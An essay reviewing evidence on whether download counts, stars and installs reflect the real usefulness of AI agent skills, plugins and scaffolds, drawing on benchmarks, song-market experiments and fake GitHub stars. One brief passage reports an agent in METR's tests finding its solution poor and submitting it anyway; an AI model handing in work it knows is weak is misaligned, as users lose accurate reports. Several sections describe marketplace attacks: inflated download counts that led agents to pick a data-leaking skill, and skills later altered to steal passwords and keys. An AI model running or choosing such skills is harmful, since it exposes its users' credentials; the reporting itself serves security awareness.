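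The new first choices raised pass rates by 4.3 to 5.8 points over the old ones, or ten more successes in 207 runs, and did nearly as well as the benchmark's own skills. Cheng and colleagues devised the method after studying results on these tasks and calculated the improvement from the same runs, so the method still needs testing on new tasks. If it holds up, users would do better to list the steps their work requires and check whether a skill covers each one than to compare download counts, which are the same for every task and so can't show this.

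How an agent combines several skills also matters. For the 41 tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues wrote plans specifying which skill to use at each step and which file to pass to the next. The pass rate was 6.5 to 11.4 points higher with these plans than with the same skills and no plan. Someone who sees a demonstration of such a workflow and installs only the skills may get much less out of them.

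In April 2026, *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* had reported a similar loss outside curated tests. The gains from skills shrank as the tests gradually became more realistic, until agents had to search 34,000 public skills with no hand-picked skill available. In the hardest settings, pass rates were close to those without skills. Rewriting the skills to suit the task recovered much of the loss if the original skills were reasonably good and relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, searching and rewriting together raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. Yet Seddik cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which developers never modified 53% of the skills they reused from registries.

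### Ninety-eight skills from a leaderboard

*SWE-Skills-Bench* tested 98 highly ranked skills from the category leaderboards of mcpmarket, a skill marketplace, all for programming work that automated tests can check. For each skill, a language model wrote ten assignments in a real software project, each with explicit acceptance criteria. Four pairings of model and scaffold attempted every assignment once with the skill and once without. On average, the finished work passed 76.6% of an assignment's checks without the skill and 76.9% with it.

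Of the 98 skills, four had a significant positive effect, two had a significant negative one, and 92 had neither. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so most of these six may not be real effects. Two are hard to dismiss because they were large and went the same way in all four pairings. The skill viper-configuration raised the score by 17.7 points, mainly because it led agents to use a standard library for reading settings. Without it, agents in half of the runs wrote their own substitute, which often failed the checks. The skill asyncio-patterns lowered the score by 17.0 points, even though it also came from a leaderboard.

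Some skills lowered scores because they were so close to the task. One assignment asked for four workflow files in a folder called ci. The skill github-actions-templates had a template for such files but put them in a different folder, and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template. It passed all 16 checks without the skill and only two with it. Across the benchmark, scores fell by 50 points or more with the skill in 118 pairs of runs, and in a third of those the agent had left out a required file or put it in the wrong place. A user who checked only the files' contents could easily have approved the work.

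The results also explain how people can honestly disagree about a skill. With vitest-unit-testing, GPT-5.4 mini in Codex improved by 41 points because the skill got it to install the project's testing tool and run the tests. The other three pairings nearly always did that without the skill, and their scores changed by −9 to +8 points.

More generally, a skill's effect in one pairing barely predicted its effect in another, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.21. For 40 of the 98 skills, the effect changed direction when the same model, Kimi K2.6, ran in Claude Code instead of Codex. Single runs of mostly ineffective skills would produce much the same pattern, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement is real. Either way, a user could learn very little from another user's measured gain, and a popularity count combines the opinions of people with many different agents.

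An average gain of 0.3 points is far below the 11.6 points that Li and colleagues found on their software tasks and the 18 points in *SkillAudit*. The choice of tasks and skills probably explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the assignments in *SWE-Skills-Bench* stated the acceptance criteria, whereas agents in *SkillAudit* saw only a general goal. Since most people don't write acceptance criteria, popular programming skills may be somewhat more useful in practice than they were in *SWE-Skills-Bench*.

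### What spreads and what gets stars

Stars and copying are both signs of popularity, but they rank repositories differently. Seddik reconstructed 2.19 million skill adoptions from the histories of GitHub projects. Seddik counted an earlier repository as the source when a later one added ten or more skill files at once and the earlier one already held at least half of those skills. Almost all copies came from a few repositories. When repositories were ranked on 1 April 2026, ranking them by how often others had already copied from them identified the sources of four times as many later copies as ranking them by stars.

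Stars and copying would agree much better if both followed quality closely, so at least one must be a poor guide to quality, and both may be. Repositories that others had already copied were more likely to attract further bulk copies, which can happen whether or not the skills are good.

Seddik's method finds distributors rather than authors. In projects that had used an installer that recorded each skill's source, the method identified that source in only 26.7% of cases. When it was wrong, it had usually picked a large catalog. Stars might therefore identify respected authors better than they identify the catalogs that spread their work.

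Copying also weakens the link between a skill's reputation and the version its users have. Only 20.9% of copies followed a later change to the source. Seddik cites adoption rates of 47% to 84% for security fixes in ordinary copied code. An author may correct a skill after complaints and earn more stars for the improved version, while most existing copies still contain the mistake.

### Highly starred skills as documents

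*From Anatomy to Smells* used a language model for most of its checks of 238 skills against 26 recommendations from 29 online guides on writing skills. Each skill came from a different repository with at least 8,000 stars and was downloaded at least ten times a week. Only one skill followed every recommendation, and the average skill departed from 10.5 of them. For example, 69% had no step for checking the result. Later revisions rarely corrected these departures. The study did not include obscure skills for comparison or test whether following the recommendations makes agents succeed more often, so it shows only that many stars don't guarantee that a skill follows recommended practice.

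In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied 31 automated checks to 138,133 skill files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. Many of the defects are trivial, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading. Others could matter more, such as descriptions that don't explain when to use the skill, which appeared in 52.3% of the files.

In repositories with at least 10,000 stars, 419 of 2,406 skills (17%) had no defects, compared with 8% of all skills. In the simple model of popularity and quality described earlier, this difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between stars and careful writing. Stars therefore provide some information about quality, but most highly starred skills still failed at least one check.

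A well-written skill isn't necessarily a useful one. Zhang and colleagues tested one practical effect of the defects they identified by running keyword searches over 20,000 skills. When they searched with a skill's own metadata, that skill ranked first 88.5% of the time if its description had no defects and 82.6% of the time if it did. Real agents choose skills with a language model, which may cope better with a poor description. No one has measured how most of the other defects affect an agent's work.

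Thoroughness can also mislead a reader comparing two listings, who could easily take the longer skill for the better one. When Li and colleagues grouped their tasks by the length and detail of the skills, scores rose 21.5 points on tasks with standard-length skills and only 0.7 points on tasks with the most comprehensive ones. The groups contained different tasks, so length may not be the cause of the difference.

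In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) tried to improve skills automatically, using programs that repeatedly rewrite a skill file and keep the versions with the best scores. When the score was a grade for the document itself, the grade went up but the agent did no better. This does not rule out that well-written skills are somewhat better on average, because an optimizer of this kind exploits every difference between a good grade and a useful file. Authors who revise their skills to win stars face a milder form of the same pressure.

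The researchers then scored each version by whether Claude Code did better with it than without it on the same task. The tasks came from past changes to three software projects. One program, GEPA, raised the score by an average of 4.9 points, and the other, SkillOpt, raised it by 0.1. Neither gain was statistically significant, because each project supplied only 20 to 26 tasks for the final test. The work cost about $2,000 in model use, which few people would spend before recommending a file.

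A maintainer of one of the projects read the resulting files and found knowledge that normally comes only from working on the project, padded with general advice the agent didn't need. On two real problems from that project, the agent finished in less than half the time with either file. The maintainer's approval may reflect a benefit that the final test was too small to detect, or the pleasure of seeing the project described accurately. One reader and two problems are too few to tell which.

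### A correlation still to be measured

No published study seems to measure the benefit of many skills and correlate it with their stars, downloads or installs. Cheng and colleagues used downloads only to decide which skills to consider. *SWE-Skills-Bench* does not report a relation between a skill's place on the leaderboard and its effect. When Ying and colleagues tested slide and website skills, they included only popular ones.

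The closest attempt to answer this question covers whole agents rather than skills. *AgentPulse* (2026) compares its combined score for 35 agents with their GitHub stars, installs in the code editor VS Code, and the number of questions about them on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The rank correlation with installs was 0.44, but 24 of the 35 agents had no VS Code extension and counted as zero, so the figure mainly reflects whether an agent had an extension at all. *AgentPulse* also uses adoption as a standard for checking its score, but whether adoption is a reliable standard is still an open question.

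Some marketplaces publish evaluations as well as counts. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected security results from ClawHub and evaluation results from SkillHub and SkillNet. Security results can't replace measurements of benefit, because the correlation between skills' benefit and their safety scores was only 0.11 in *SkillAudit*.

Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Cheng and colleagues had a download count for every marketplace skill they ran, and *SWE-Skills-Bench* lists the effects of its 98 skills by name, so other researchers could look up those skills' stars and installs. But 98 skills are too few to reliably detect a weak correlation. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 190 skills, even with exact measurements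 of each skill's benefit.

Measurements of a skill's benefit are very noisy. If quality means the benefit that carries over from one agent to another, the correlations between pairings in *SWE-Skills-Bench* suggest that at most about a fifth of the variation in one agent's results reflects quality. A true correlation of 0.2 with quality would then be measured as 0.09, and a single-agent study would need almost a thousand skills to detect it.

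## Faked download counts and the effect of being ranked first

Even a precise correlation between downloads and benefit would not show why people install popular skills. Some people install a skill because they have heard it works well and others because it is at the top of the list, but both kinds of download add equally to the count. Faked counts help separate these motives because they make a skill look popular without changing what it does.

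Choosing mainly by popularity is called herding, and it is often sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks a restaurant with people waiting outside, assuming they know more. The assumption fails if most people joined the queue because it was long, or if somebody paid them to stand there.

### Demonstrations on real users

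In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" on ClawHub, then named ClawdHub. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill was advertised as a way to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. When an agent used it, the user saw the message "YOU JUST GOT PWNED (harmlessly.)" O'Reilly exploited a flaw in the site to raise the skill's download count past 4,000, which put it at the top of the chart. The Stack reports that developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

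Neither outlet gives the number of real downloads, and it may have been small. A later copy of the listing, SecureClaw's *What would Elon do*, shows 4,501 downloads but only three installs, though it is unclear what the site counts as an install. MITRE (2026), a research organization that catalogs attacks on AI systems, repeats the faked figure, describing the skill as "achieving 4,000+ downloads within a single hour". A reader could easily take that for the number of people who were deceived.

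*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a second demonstration on ClawHub, disclosed to the marketplace on 16 March. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and inflated its download count until it ranked first in its category. By the company's own figures, agents then ran the skill about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Each run sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain.

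The total counts runs, not users. An agent that used the skill ten times a day would account for 60 runs in six days, so 65 such agents could have produced the whole total. Runs are still better evidence of adoption than downloads, because a run means somebody's agent used the skill.

Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent of its own to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked Silverfort's skill and explained that it had the highest score, which ClawHub's search calculated partly from downloads. This was only one request, and the skill suited it. But if many users leave the choice to agents that rely on the same score, the agents could all make the same mistake, whereas human users would differ in what they like and distrust.

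AIR, another security company, used genuine stars earned by other work. It got a skill for building landing pages accepted into a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. AIR says that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents and that every security scanner it tried rated the skill safe. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed the number and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. The advertisement may have brought in most of the users, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of the stars.

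Criminals have also exploited download counts that came from real installations. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity had found copies of existing skills on skills.sh that were harmless at first. Once the copies had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and keys, so new users saw a count built up by an earlier, harmless version. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs by Zenity's count, which includes repeat installs by the same users.

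These cases show that real people and agents will install skills whose popularity is false or borrowed, but not how many would have installed them anyway. An Outlook skill is useful to many people, and some would have found Silverfort's by searching. To measure the effect of the download count, Silverfort would have needed to compare its skill with an equivalent one that had an accurate count. Researchers have run that kind of comparison with songs.

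### One set of songs, eight charts

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated each song from one to five stars, and could then download it. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

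The researchers randomly divided the participants who saw counts among eight "worlds". Every song started at zero in every world, and each world's counts included only its own participants' downloads. The worlds were therefore like eight reruns of history with the same songs and similar people. The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning how much people like it when nobody influences them, by its downloads in the group without counts.

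In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, sorted from most to least downloaded for participants who saw counts. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. The difference between worlds is how much a song's share of all downloads differed, on average, from one world to another. For the group without counts, it compares two random halves of the group. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives the following averages for the two experiments.

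| Experiment | Counts shown? | Gini coefficient | Difference between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | No | 0.25 | 0.5 points |
| Grid in random order | Yes | 0.35 | 0.8 points |
| Single column | No | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Single column, ranked by downloads | Yes | 0.51 | 1.3 points |

The average share among 48 songs is 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points is more than half of that. Luck among the first few participants evidently mattered a great deal, most of all when the counts also determined the order. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

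Krumme and colleagues found that participants were more likely to click on songs near the top of the column even when the order was random and they saw no counts. In a marketplace that ranks by downloads, part of the benefit of a high count is therefore that people see the item first, including people who ignore the counts.

Krumme and colleagues also separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. They concluded that the download counts influenced only the first decision, and that people who had heard a song judged it for themselves. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from a simulation in which popularity and position affect the chance that somebody listens, while each song has a fixed chance of being downloaded after a listen. The simulation reproduced the second experiment closely, with a Gini coefficient of 0.52 against the real 0.51, and the first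 less well (0.40 against 0.35).

### Turning the chart upside down

In the 2006 experiments, the early leaders emerged by chance. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity so that the least popular songs appeared to be the favorites. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also weakened the relation between a song's appeal and its popularity, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because they followed the chart to songs they didn't like.

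According to van de Rijt (2019), *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a false lead lasts only if the share of newcomers who choose the inferior option is at least as large as its share of past choices. If it is smaller, the lead shrinks, which reduces the pressure on later newcomers to conform, and the lead shrinks further. Van de Rijt applied this test to six earlier studies, including the song experiments, and found the better options gaining ground in all of them. In a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, the better option ended up ahead every time.

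The two song studies can be reconciled, because a bad song with a faked count could keep much of its advantage until the experiment stopped even if that advantage was shrinking. According to van de Rijt, the corrections in the song market were incomplete when the trials ended.

Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the second experiment from 2,500 listens to 100,000. Downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51, so people were finding better songs. But early luck was still affecting the charts, because the average difference between worlds fell only from 1.2 points to 0.8, while in simulated worlds without download counts it practically disappeared.

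Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found in *Social Influence Bias* that a single false vote can have a lasting effect. As *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the experiment, they randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments on a social news site one positive vote, one negative vote or no vote. The positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%, but users corrected the false negative votes. If skills work the same way, faking popularity for one's own skill would be more effective than faking complaints about a rival's.

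### Are skills like songs?

A listener knows within minutes whether a song is appealing, but a user may need dozens of runs to learn how often a skill fails, as the arithmetic of five-task trials showed. Errors in popularity should therefore take longer to correct for skills than for songs, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of the difference.

Van de Rijt's own example has two options, A and B. Only 15% of people would choose A without outside influence, but by accident 95% of the first group chose it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own preferences and to the crowd, 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. More generally, let w be the weight that newcomers give to their own judgment:

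chance of choosing A = w × 15% + (1 − w) × A's current share

If the count updates after every choice, the gap between A's share and 15% shrinks in proportion to the total number of choices raised to the power −w. With w at one half, A loses its overall majority once the total reaches about five times its starting value. If newcomers can hardly judge for themselves and w is only one tenth, the total has to reach nearly 4,000 times its starting value. The lead eventually disappears, but by then the skill, the models and the marketplace will probably have changed.

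People can sometimes correct a wrong majority even when each of them has only weak evidence. One of the studies that van de Rijt reanalyzed gave each participant a single ball from one of two urns and asked which urn it came from. One ball is weak evidence, rather like one run with a skill. Participants still relied on their own ball often enough for wrong majorities to shrink. In theory, they should have ignored it and copied the others after seeing several agree, which could have let a wrong answer spread indefinitely.

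But those participants saw their ball before they answered, whereas someone who downloads a skill has usually not tried it yet. This difference from the song market is more serious than the slow discovery of failures, because it changes what the count measures. In the song market, the count rose only when someone listened to a song and wanted to keep it, which happened after about 39% of listens. A marketplace download corresponds to the decision to listen, which is the decision Krumme and colleagues found popularity to influence. So a skill that every user tries once and deletes gains as many downloads as one that every user keeps.

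A download count can therefore correct only toward the choice people would make from the listing alone, based on the name, description and author. In the song market, how often people clicked on a song without seeing any counts was practically unrelated to how often they downloaded it after listening (R² = 0.012). Skill descriptions are more informative than song titles, so the relation is probably stronger for skills, but nobody seems to have measured it.

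Van de Rijt's result also assumes that people can consider unpopular options as easily as popular ones, and explicitly excludes cases such as limited shelf space. Participants in the song market could scroll through all 48 songs, but ClawHub has tens of thousands of skills, too many to scroll through. A good skill far down the list may therefore never get the few users it needs to start rising.

Users would still quickly notice a plainly broken skill, such as an email skill that can't log in, and could complain or warn their colleagues. Skills that seem to work are the most likely to keep a lead gained from faked downloads.

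### Bought stars on GitHub

The best evidence on how false counts affect software comes from GitHub. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for stars that people had probably bought or traded. Their program looked for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within 30 days of each other.

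The program flagged 6.0 million of 326 million stars. Sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal, so fake stars on a repository don't prove that anyone bought them for it. He and colleagues therefore counted a campaign only if a repository had received more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month, these made up most of that month's stars, and they exceeded 10% of the repository's total stars. That left 18,617 repositories. Some of these may not have involved bought stars, but by January 2025 about 90% of them were no longer on GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The program also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign.

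Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, so He and colleagues infer that they were probably malware. In a sample of those still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and malware. At the peak, in July 2024, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a suspected fake-star campaign.

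He and colleagues tested whether fake stars attract real ones by modeling how a repository's real stars each month depended on its earlier real and fake stars. Doubling a month's fake stars was associated with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after. Doubling its real stars was associated with about 29% more the next month. But doubling the total number of fake stars more than two months old was associated with about 3% fewer new real stars.

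Real stars may predict further stars partly because the project is good or in the news. Fake stars only raise the displayed count, so the gap between 5% and 29% suggests that the count itself is a small part of why popular projects keep gaining stars. But the comparison is observational, and He and colleagues point out that an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that few people want, which would make fake stars look less effective than they are.

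The weak effect on GitHub is consistent with Silverfort's result. Bought stars usually changed the number beside a project without moving the project to the top of a list, while Silverfort's faked downloads did both. GitHub's Trending page, which promotes fast-growing projects, apparently filtered out most of the fakes, since He and colleagues found only 78 of the 18,617 repositories in an archive of the page, though the archive covered just five programming languages. In the song market too, counts had a much larger effect when they determined the order. GitHub visitors can also look at a project's bug reports and recent changes, and a neglected project with thousands of stars may arouse suspicion.

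### What the marketplaces have changed

ClawHub has made its download counts harder to fake. In January, O'Reilly found no limit on repeated downloads. By March the site had limits and counted each user at most once an hour per skill. Silverfort still found another flaw, which it says ClawHub's developers fixed in under 24 hours. Even without faking, the count can exceed the number of people who downloaded a skill, because a user who downloads it again the next day counts twice.

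Most of the other changes concern malicious skills. After researchers reported attacks in February 2026, ClawHub began scanning published skills and blocking downloads of those it flagged, according to Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research group. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available between February and May, which ClawHub then deleted. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills identified in Zenity's report. TechRadar notes that this doesn't remove copies users have already installed.

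ClawHub's listings now also link to security audits, which occasionally include information about whether a skill works. According to ClawHub's audit of Clawhub Top, a skill that reports on the marketplace's rankings, the advertised daily Telegram notification is "not actually implemented" in the skill's scripts. A user could learn that from the audit before installing the skill, but not from its download count.

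## Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones, in plugins and on leaderboards

The Superpowers plugin makes Claude Code work like a careful software team. Before writing any code, the agent asks the user questions, proposes designs and writes a detailed plan. It then writes tests that fail at first, writes code until they pass, and has another agent review the work. The user can see all of these steps. According to Anthropic's official listing, *Superpowers*, the plugin has 1,009,371 installs, though it is unclear whether that number falls when people remove it.

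Jesse Vincent, a programmer who has led the Perl language project, released Superpowers in October 2025, just after Claude Code began to support plugins. Willison recommended it that month in *Superpowers*, a post on a widely read programming blog. He knew Vincent's earlier work with agents and admired the ideas in the files, but did not compare results with and without the plugin.

### Nine set-ups on three tasks

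*AI Coding Tool Benchmark* (Tran, 2026) compared plain Claude Code with eight popular additions to it, including Superpowers. All nine set-ups ran Claude Opus 4.6 on three tasks from a financial company's code: building a feature, fixing a bug, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Each set-up did the feature task four times and the other two tasks twice each. Three models from different companies then scored the code out of 200 for correctness, tests, quality and restraint, without being told which set-up had produced it. Each model scored each piece of code several times, for a total of 864 judgments.

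| Task | Plain Claude Code | Superpowers | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 121.5 | 123.4 | 125.1 |
| Bug fix | 174.8 | 155.5 | 180.9 |
| Refactoring | 160.3 | 150.8 | 163.2 |

When Tran put the scores from the three tasks on a common scale and averaged them, plain Claude Code came third and Superpowers last. A different set-up came first on each task. A solution written by a person scored about 25 points above the best set-up, so the set-ups had room to improve.

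The published 95% intervals do not quite support Tran's claim that the top four set-ups tied on every task, or the claim that Superpowers was clearly separate from all the others on the bug fix. On that task, the leader's interval lies just above that of plain Claude Code, and Superpowers' interval overlaps those of three other set-ups.

The intervals are also too narrow, as Tran acknowledges, because they treat repeated judgments of the same code as independent evidence. Judging one bug fix nine times shows how much the judges vary, but not how much the next bug fix would differ. If the plugin had no effect, both Superpowers runs would still score below both plain runs one time in six. On the refactoring task, the judges' rankings hardly agreed. A third round of judging swapped the first two places in the overall table.

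Another flaw in the bug-fix comparison is that Tran's prompt for Superpowers, unlike the others, named two of the plugin's skills, one to use at the start and one before finishing. Tran archived the earlier Superpowers runs that used an ordinary prompt and left them out of the results. On the feature task, the agent hardly used the plugin. The run logs in claude-tool-benchmark's *superpower* show that it opened one skill by itself in each of two runs and none in a third, while the prompt for the fourth run invoked the plugin's introductory skill. Superpowers' good score on that task may therefore be largely due to Claude Code itself.

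Superpowers scored low on the bug fix even though both fixes passed all five required checks, so the judges were marking down working code. With Superpowers, the agent ran tests an average of 24.5 times per attempt, more than with any other set-up. Part of that effort came from the instruction to verify the work, but as with rules files, the extra effort did not bring a better result.

*Nine Claude Code frameworks, three tasks, three judges* (claude-tool-benchmark, 2026) reports that the benchmark's designer also wrote one of the tools tested. That tool came seventh or eighth, so there is no sign of favoritism. The results provide no evidence that any of the eight additions reliably improves on plain Claude Code, but there were too few runs to rule out a useful gain.

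### Twelve runs, told several times

A smaller test favored the plugin. In *I Tested Superpowers for Claude Code*, Ahmed (2026) describes hearing about it from a colleague who said it improved first-attempt code quality by roughly 40%. By then the repository had more than 121,000 stars. Ahmed ran six sessions with the plugin and six without, two of each on simple, medium and complex tasks, with a limit of $2 per session. With Superpowers, the average session cost 9% less and used 14% fewer tokens, although simple tasks used more. Ahmed also rated the code from the Superpowers sessions higher for correctness, structure and test coverage, but slightly lower for handling unexpected inputs.

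A 9% saving over six sessions is well within ordinary variation. A post on the Cursor forum, *What should count as evidence for a token-saving agent tool?*, reports that two runs of the same large task without any plugin differed in cost by 43%. Ahmed was more impressed that the variance in token use was two to three times lower with the plugin, which, if real, would make costs easier to predict. But even if two groups of six sessions had the same true variance, their measured variances would differ by a factor of three or more about a quarter of the time.

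Ahmed warns that twelve sessions are not a statistically significant sample, but other accounts repeat the figures without the warning. MindStudio's *5 Claude Code Skills That Cut Token Costs by Up to 70%* says that "someone" ran the twelve sessions and calls them "a controlled test". An automatic summary, ccm-design-engineer's *Superpowers Plugin Enforces Claude Code Discipline*, gives the same percentages and the same $2 limit, and seems to draw on another account. A newcomer who read all three could easily count them as three confirmations, when there may have been only one set of runs.

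Vincent intended people to use the plugin while answering the agent's questions, but neither Tran nor Ahmed tested it that way. Ahmed recalls that in ordinary use the agent asked which kind of login a request meant, which Ahmed had not yet considered. An unattended test may therefore miss the plugin's main benefit, as it may with the Karpathy guidelines' advice to ask questions.

No larger test of Superpowers seems to exist, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of other skills. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, most programming skills had no detectable effect. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* found the largest gains from skills that lay out a specific procedure, with exact commands and report formats, and smaller gains from general guidance on testing and code quality. Superpowers prescribes a procedure too, but for programming in general, which a strong model may already have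 learned.

### Planning compared with trying again

Leaderboards that compare scaffolds offer far more data on whether planning, review and similar steps help. The ones discussed here use automatic checks instead of the human preference votes used by leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, so a scaffold gains nothing by merely looking thorough.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues gave an early warning about elaborate designs in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They reran three leading agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. When a test failed, one agent debugged the code, one wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and one explored alternative solutions in a branching search. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with much simpler methods. The first asked the model again, up to five times, until the code passed the example tests. The second did the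 same but raised the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, after each failure. The third began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only when the tests failed.

The best of the three elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than retrying with a rising temperature. Two of them cost over 50% more than retrying, and the third, a branching search, cost over 50 times more. The papers that introduced these agents had not compared them with simple retries, so readers had credited reflection and debugging with gains that retrying would also have brought.

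HumanEval's problems are short, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and reflection may help on harder ones. Retrying also depends on having a test that can tell a good attempt from a bad one, and most people's requests don't include one. This may be the best argument for a plugin that has the agent write tests first, since the agent can then use them to decide whether to stop or try again. The tests help only if they check what the user wanted, and an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably write tests with the same mistake.

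### Plain scaffolds with current models

Very simple scaffolds still compete on much harder tasks. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. According to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), SWE-bench's official "Bash Only" leaderboard runs every model on mini-SWE-agent so that differences in score come from the models. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* notes that the top three entries on the public leaderboard for the harder SWE-bench Pro in September 2026 also used mini-SWE-agent. A leaderboard with only one scaffold can't show whether another would have done better.

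Some results do allow that comparison. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists several models both with Terminus 2, the benchmark's own plain scaffold, and with a company's product. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists two models with both mini-SWE-agent and the fuller SWE-agent.

| Benchmark and model | Plainer scaffold | Fuller scaffold | Difference (points) |
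|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminus 2, 66.1% | Claude Code, 69.7% | +3.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2, 70.3% | Gemini CLI, 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro | Terminus 2, 74.4% | Gemini CLI, 66.3% | −8.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 50.2% | SWE-agent, 51.6% | +1.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 43.0% | SWE-agent, 50.5% | +7.5 |

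The fuller scaffold scores one point higher on average, but the differences range from eight points lower to more than seven points higher. Each Terminal-Bench score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the loss with Gemini 3 Pro is the only clear difference among the three pairs on that benchmark.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made a similar comparison because people doubted that its own scaffolds showed the models' full abilities. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no significant difference between scaffolds for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Across many random resamples of the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did better in Codex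 than in METR's scaffold 14.5% of the time.

The products in METR's comparison were not always more elaborate than the scaffolds they were compared with. Codex is simpler than Triframe, the scaffold GPT-5 used at METR, in which one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and still others rate them. METR also noticed that visible planning could backfire. In one run, Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. As with Superpowers, these tasks had no user to step in, and METR's staff expect that the products would look better with one.

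Scaffolds that solve similar numbers of tasks can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most eight points, and most of those differences could be chance. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A user who compared such scaffolds only by whether they finish the job would see little difference between them, even though their bills could differ greatly.

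### When the scaffold makes a large difference

The strongest evidence that scaffolds do matter comes from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. It is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. HAL's team had tested models in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for this benchmark. In December 2025, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold based on Claude Code. Their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and HAL's *Claude Code* page give these scores:

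| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score but lowered Opus 4.1's. HAL's team is unsure why. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, an elaborate scaffold can become a handicap while the stars it earned with older models still attract users.

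The time allowed for each task also matters. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2, a plain scaffold, lowered its accuracy on Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points, but that allowing more time per task closed the gap.

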